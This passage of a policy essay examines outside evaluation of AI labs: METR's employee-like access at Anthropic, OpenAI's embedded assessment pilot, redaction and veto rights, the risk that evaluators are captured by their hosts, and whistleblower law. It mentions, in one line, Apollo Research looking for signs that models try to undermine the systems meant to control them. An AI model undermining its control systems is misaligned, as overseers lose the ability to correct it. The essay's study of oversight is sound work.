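A lab's leader can cancel any of these remedies. Outside evaluations are harder to cancel, although labs still decide which evaluators get access and on what terms.

METR's right to publish its findings about Anthropic grew during 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February risk report, but allowed it and redacted nothing. METR sent Anthropic its objections on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR then produced a second review that left out two objections because it expected Anthropic to fix those problems. METR (2026) recommends reading the original.

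*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report in October, when Anthropic still had a veto. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had meanwhile announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. The six evaluators have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

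| METR's work | Could Anthropic block publication? | What could Anthropic redact? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report | Yes | Sensitive information |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section | Yes | Any part |
| November assessment of research speed | METR mentions only redactions | Any non-public information |
| Terms announced in October | No | Narrow categories set in advance |

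Anthropic had broader redaction rights for the November assessment than under the terms it had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because METR had started the assessment in August. Even under the new terms, Anthropic decides what falls into the redaction categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

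Access can also shrink during a project. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Brinsa says that Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other labs go faster. Both points are probably true. Ajeya Cotra (now at METR, but writing for herself) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement.

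OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the systems meant to control them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

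In September Altman pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. OpenAI's announcement covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not how staff arrive at their forecasts. METR's assessment of Anthropic came closer to covering this, because its evidence included staff surveys and interviews.

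### Whether evaluators come to think like their hosts

An evaluator who works among a lab's staff for months could pick up their outlook. Anthropic compares its arrangement to American regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, where examiners have had this problem. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One official told him of seeing "capture" set in within three weeks, which is shorter than the eleven weeks METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted.

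Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was never independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

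Such overlaps are hard to avoid because there are so few experts. METR now lists Greenblatt, whose forecasts the AI Futures Project has drawn on, as a member of its technical staff. It also lists a Tom Cunningham, who appears to be the economist who left OpenAI. If METR, independent forecasters and lab researchers all agree about timelines, they will often have talked to each other first.

METR has publicly disputed parts of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, which suggests that it has not so far adopted its host's views. It has also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. That risk could affect what METR reports even if its staff's private beliefs never changed.

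Most existing safeguards concern money. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, which raises the question of who should pay them.

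An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. The company has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

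Rules about money may miss the larger influence of social and professional surroundings. One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that owning shares hardly affected their decisions at work, and that the distortions from these surroundings seemed far larger. Rotating evaluators would help reduce this influence, but each newcomer would need weeks to learn the lab's systems. Evaluators could also record their forecasts before they arrive and again when they leave, while colleagues who stayed outside judge the same documents. Six people are too few to prove that the lab caused a shift, but readers would at least know that the evaluators' views had changed.

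### Legal protection for staff who speak out

Evaluators need a lab's permission to be there, but whistleblower laws protect employees whether or not the lab agrees. Some of what the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter called for has since become law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most evaluators but probably not an engineer who builds models and notices a problem. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone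 who reports through it monthly updates.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. It is less clear how much this helps someone working in San Francisco. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats anonymous staff surveys as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. Labs that signed it could add a few forecasting questions to surveys they may already run.

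Neither law protects someone merely for thinking the chief executive's date is wrong. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose an evaluator privately puts the chance that a model can replace junior researchers at 45 per cent, ticks "below 50 per cent", and then reads in the lab's risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The report's sentence is accurate, so the evaluator would have little to report.
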